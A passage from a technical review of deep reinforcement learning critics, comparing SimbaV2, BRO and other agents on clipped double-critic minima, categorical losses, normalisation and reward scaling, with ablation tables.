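*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum of two critics on some tasks but not others. Its agent, SimbaV2, is a Soft Actor-Critic with a categorical critic of 101 atoms. It rescales the features to length 1 after each block of layers, in place of layer normalisation, and rescales the weights the same way after every update. It also scales the rewards so that the returns fit the range of the atoms, from −5 to 5.

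SimbaV2 takes the smaller of two critics' estimates on the 19 tasks from MuJoCo and HumanoidBench, where an episode can end early because the robot has failed, for example by falling. It does not take the minimum on the 38 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and MyoSuite, which simulates human muscles and joints. Episodes in those tasks run to their full length. The paper lists this choice as a setting and does not test the alternatives. One possible reason is that overestimating a risky action does more harm when a fall ends the episode, since the agent then loses all later reward.

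The following table compares the five agents.

| Agent | Critic's distribution | Correction | Effect of changing it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | quantiles | none (average of critics) | adding the minimum lowered scores | scores, mean Q-values |
| SimbaV2 | 101 atoms | minimum on 19 of 57 tasks | not tested | scores |
| FastTD3 | atoms, as in C51 | minimum, tuned per task | the average generally did worse | scores |
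| D2AC | 101 or 201 atoms | distribution with the smaller mean | removing it lowered scores on three tasks | scores |
| DSDPG | generated samples | top quarter of samples dropped | removing it lowered scores substantially | scores |

### Distributional loss, normalisation and network size

SimbaV2's ablations help separate the effect of the loss from that of the network. Lee and colleagues replaced the categorical critic with an ordinary one trained on squared error, kept the rest of the agent the same and ran three seeds per task. Scores are relative to a reference for each benchmark, such as TD3's score on MuJoCo or the maximum return on the DeepMind Control Suite.

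| Tasks | Minimum used | Categorical critic | Ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (5) | yes | 1.617 | 1.343 |
| HumanoidBench (14) | yes | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| DeepMind Control, easier (21) | no | 0.874 | 0.868 |
| DeepMind Control, hard (7) | no | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| MyoSuite (10) | no | 0.847 | 0.757 |
| All (57) | | 0.892 | 0.846 |

On the 28 DeepMind Control tasks, the ordinary critic, used without the minimum, scored almost the same as the categorical critic. The normalised network and the reward scaling are therefore the likely reasons the estimates stayed usable there, since the ordinary critic has neither a return distribution nor a capped range of atoms. The categorical critic helped clearly on MuJoCo, where the agent already used the minimum, and on MyoSuite, where it did not. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier training when returns vary widely, which would be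 an indirect benefit. However, the intervals around the overall scores overlap, and the paper does not report value errors.

Removing one part of the normalisation, the rescaling of the network's input to length 1, lowered the overall score from 0.892 to 0.809, a larger drop than replacing the loss caused. The distributional loss also did not make up for missing normalisation. A version with the distributional critic and the reward scaling, but without the normalisation of features and weights, did not improve with more updates per step, whereas the full agent rose from 0.892 to 0.911 when the number of updates went from two to eight.

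In BRO, quantile critics helped less as the network grew, improving performance with about one million and five million parameters but not with 26 million. Nauman and colleagues suggest that a very large network makes many specialised techniques unnecessary. Their result concerns scores, so it does not show whether quantiles helped small networks by reducing overestimation or by making learning easier in some other way.

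The choice of distribution mattered as well. Nauman and colleagues also tried what they describe as naive applications of C51's categorical critic and HL-Gauss in BRO, and training was so unstable that many runs did not finish. SimbaV2 gets a categorical critic to work in a similar agent by rescaling the rewards as training proceeds. It divides them by the standard deviation of the returns or by a fifth of the highest return so far, whichever is larger. If returns reach 100 with a standard deviation of 2, the divisor is 20, and the highest return becomes 5, the value of the top atom. Dividing by the standard deviation alone would make it 50, far outside the range. Lee and colleagues found that using only the standard deviation lowered scores on the easier DeepMind Control tasks from 0.874 to 0.824.
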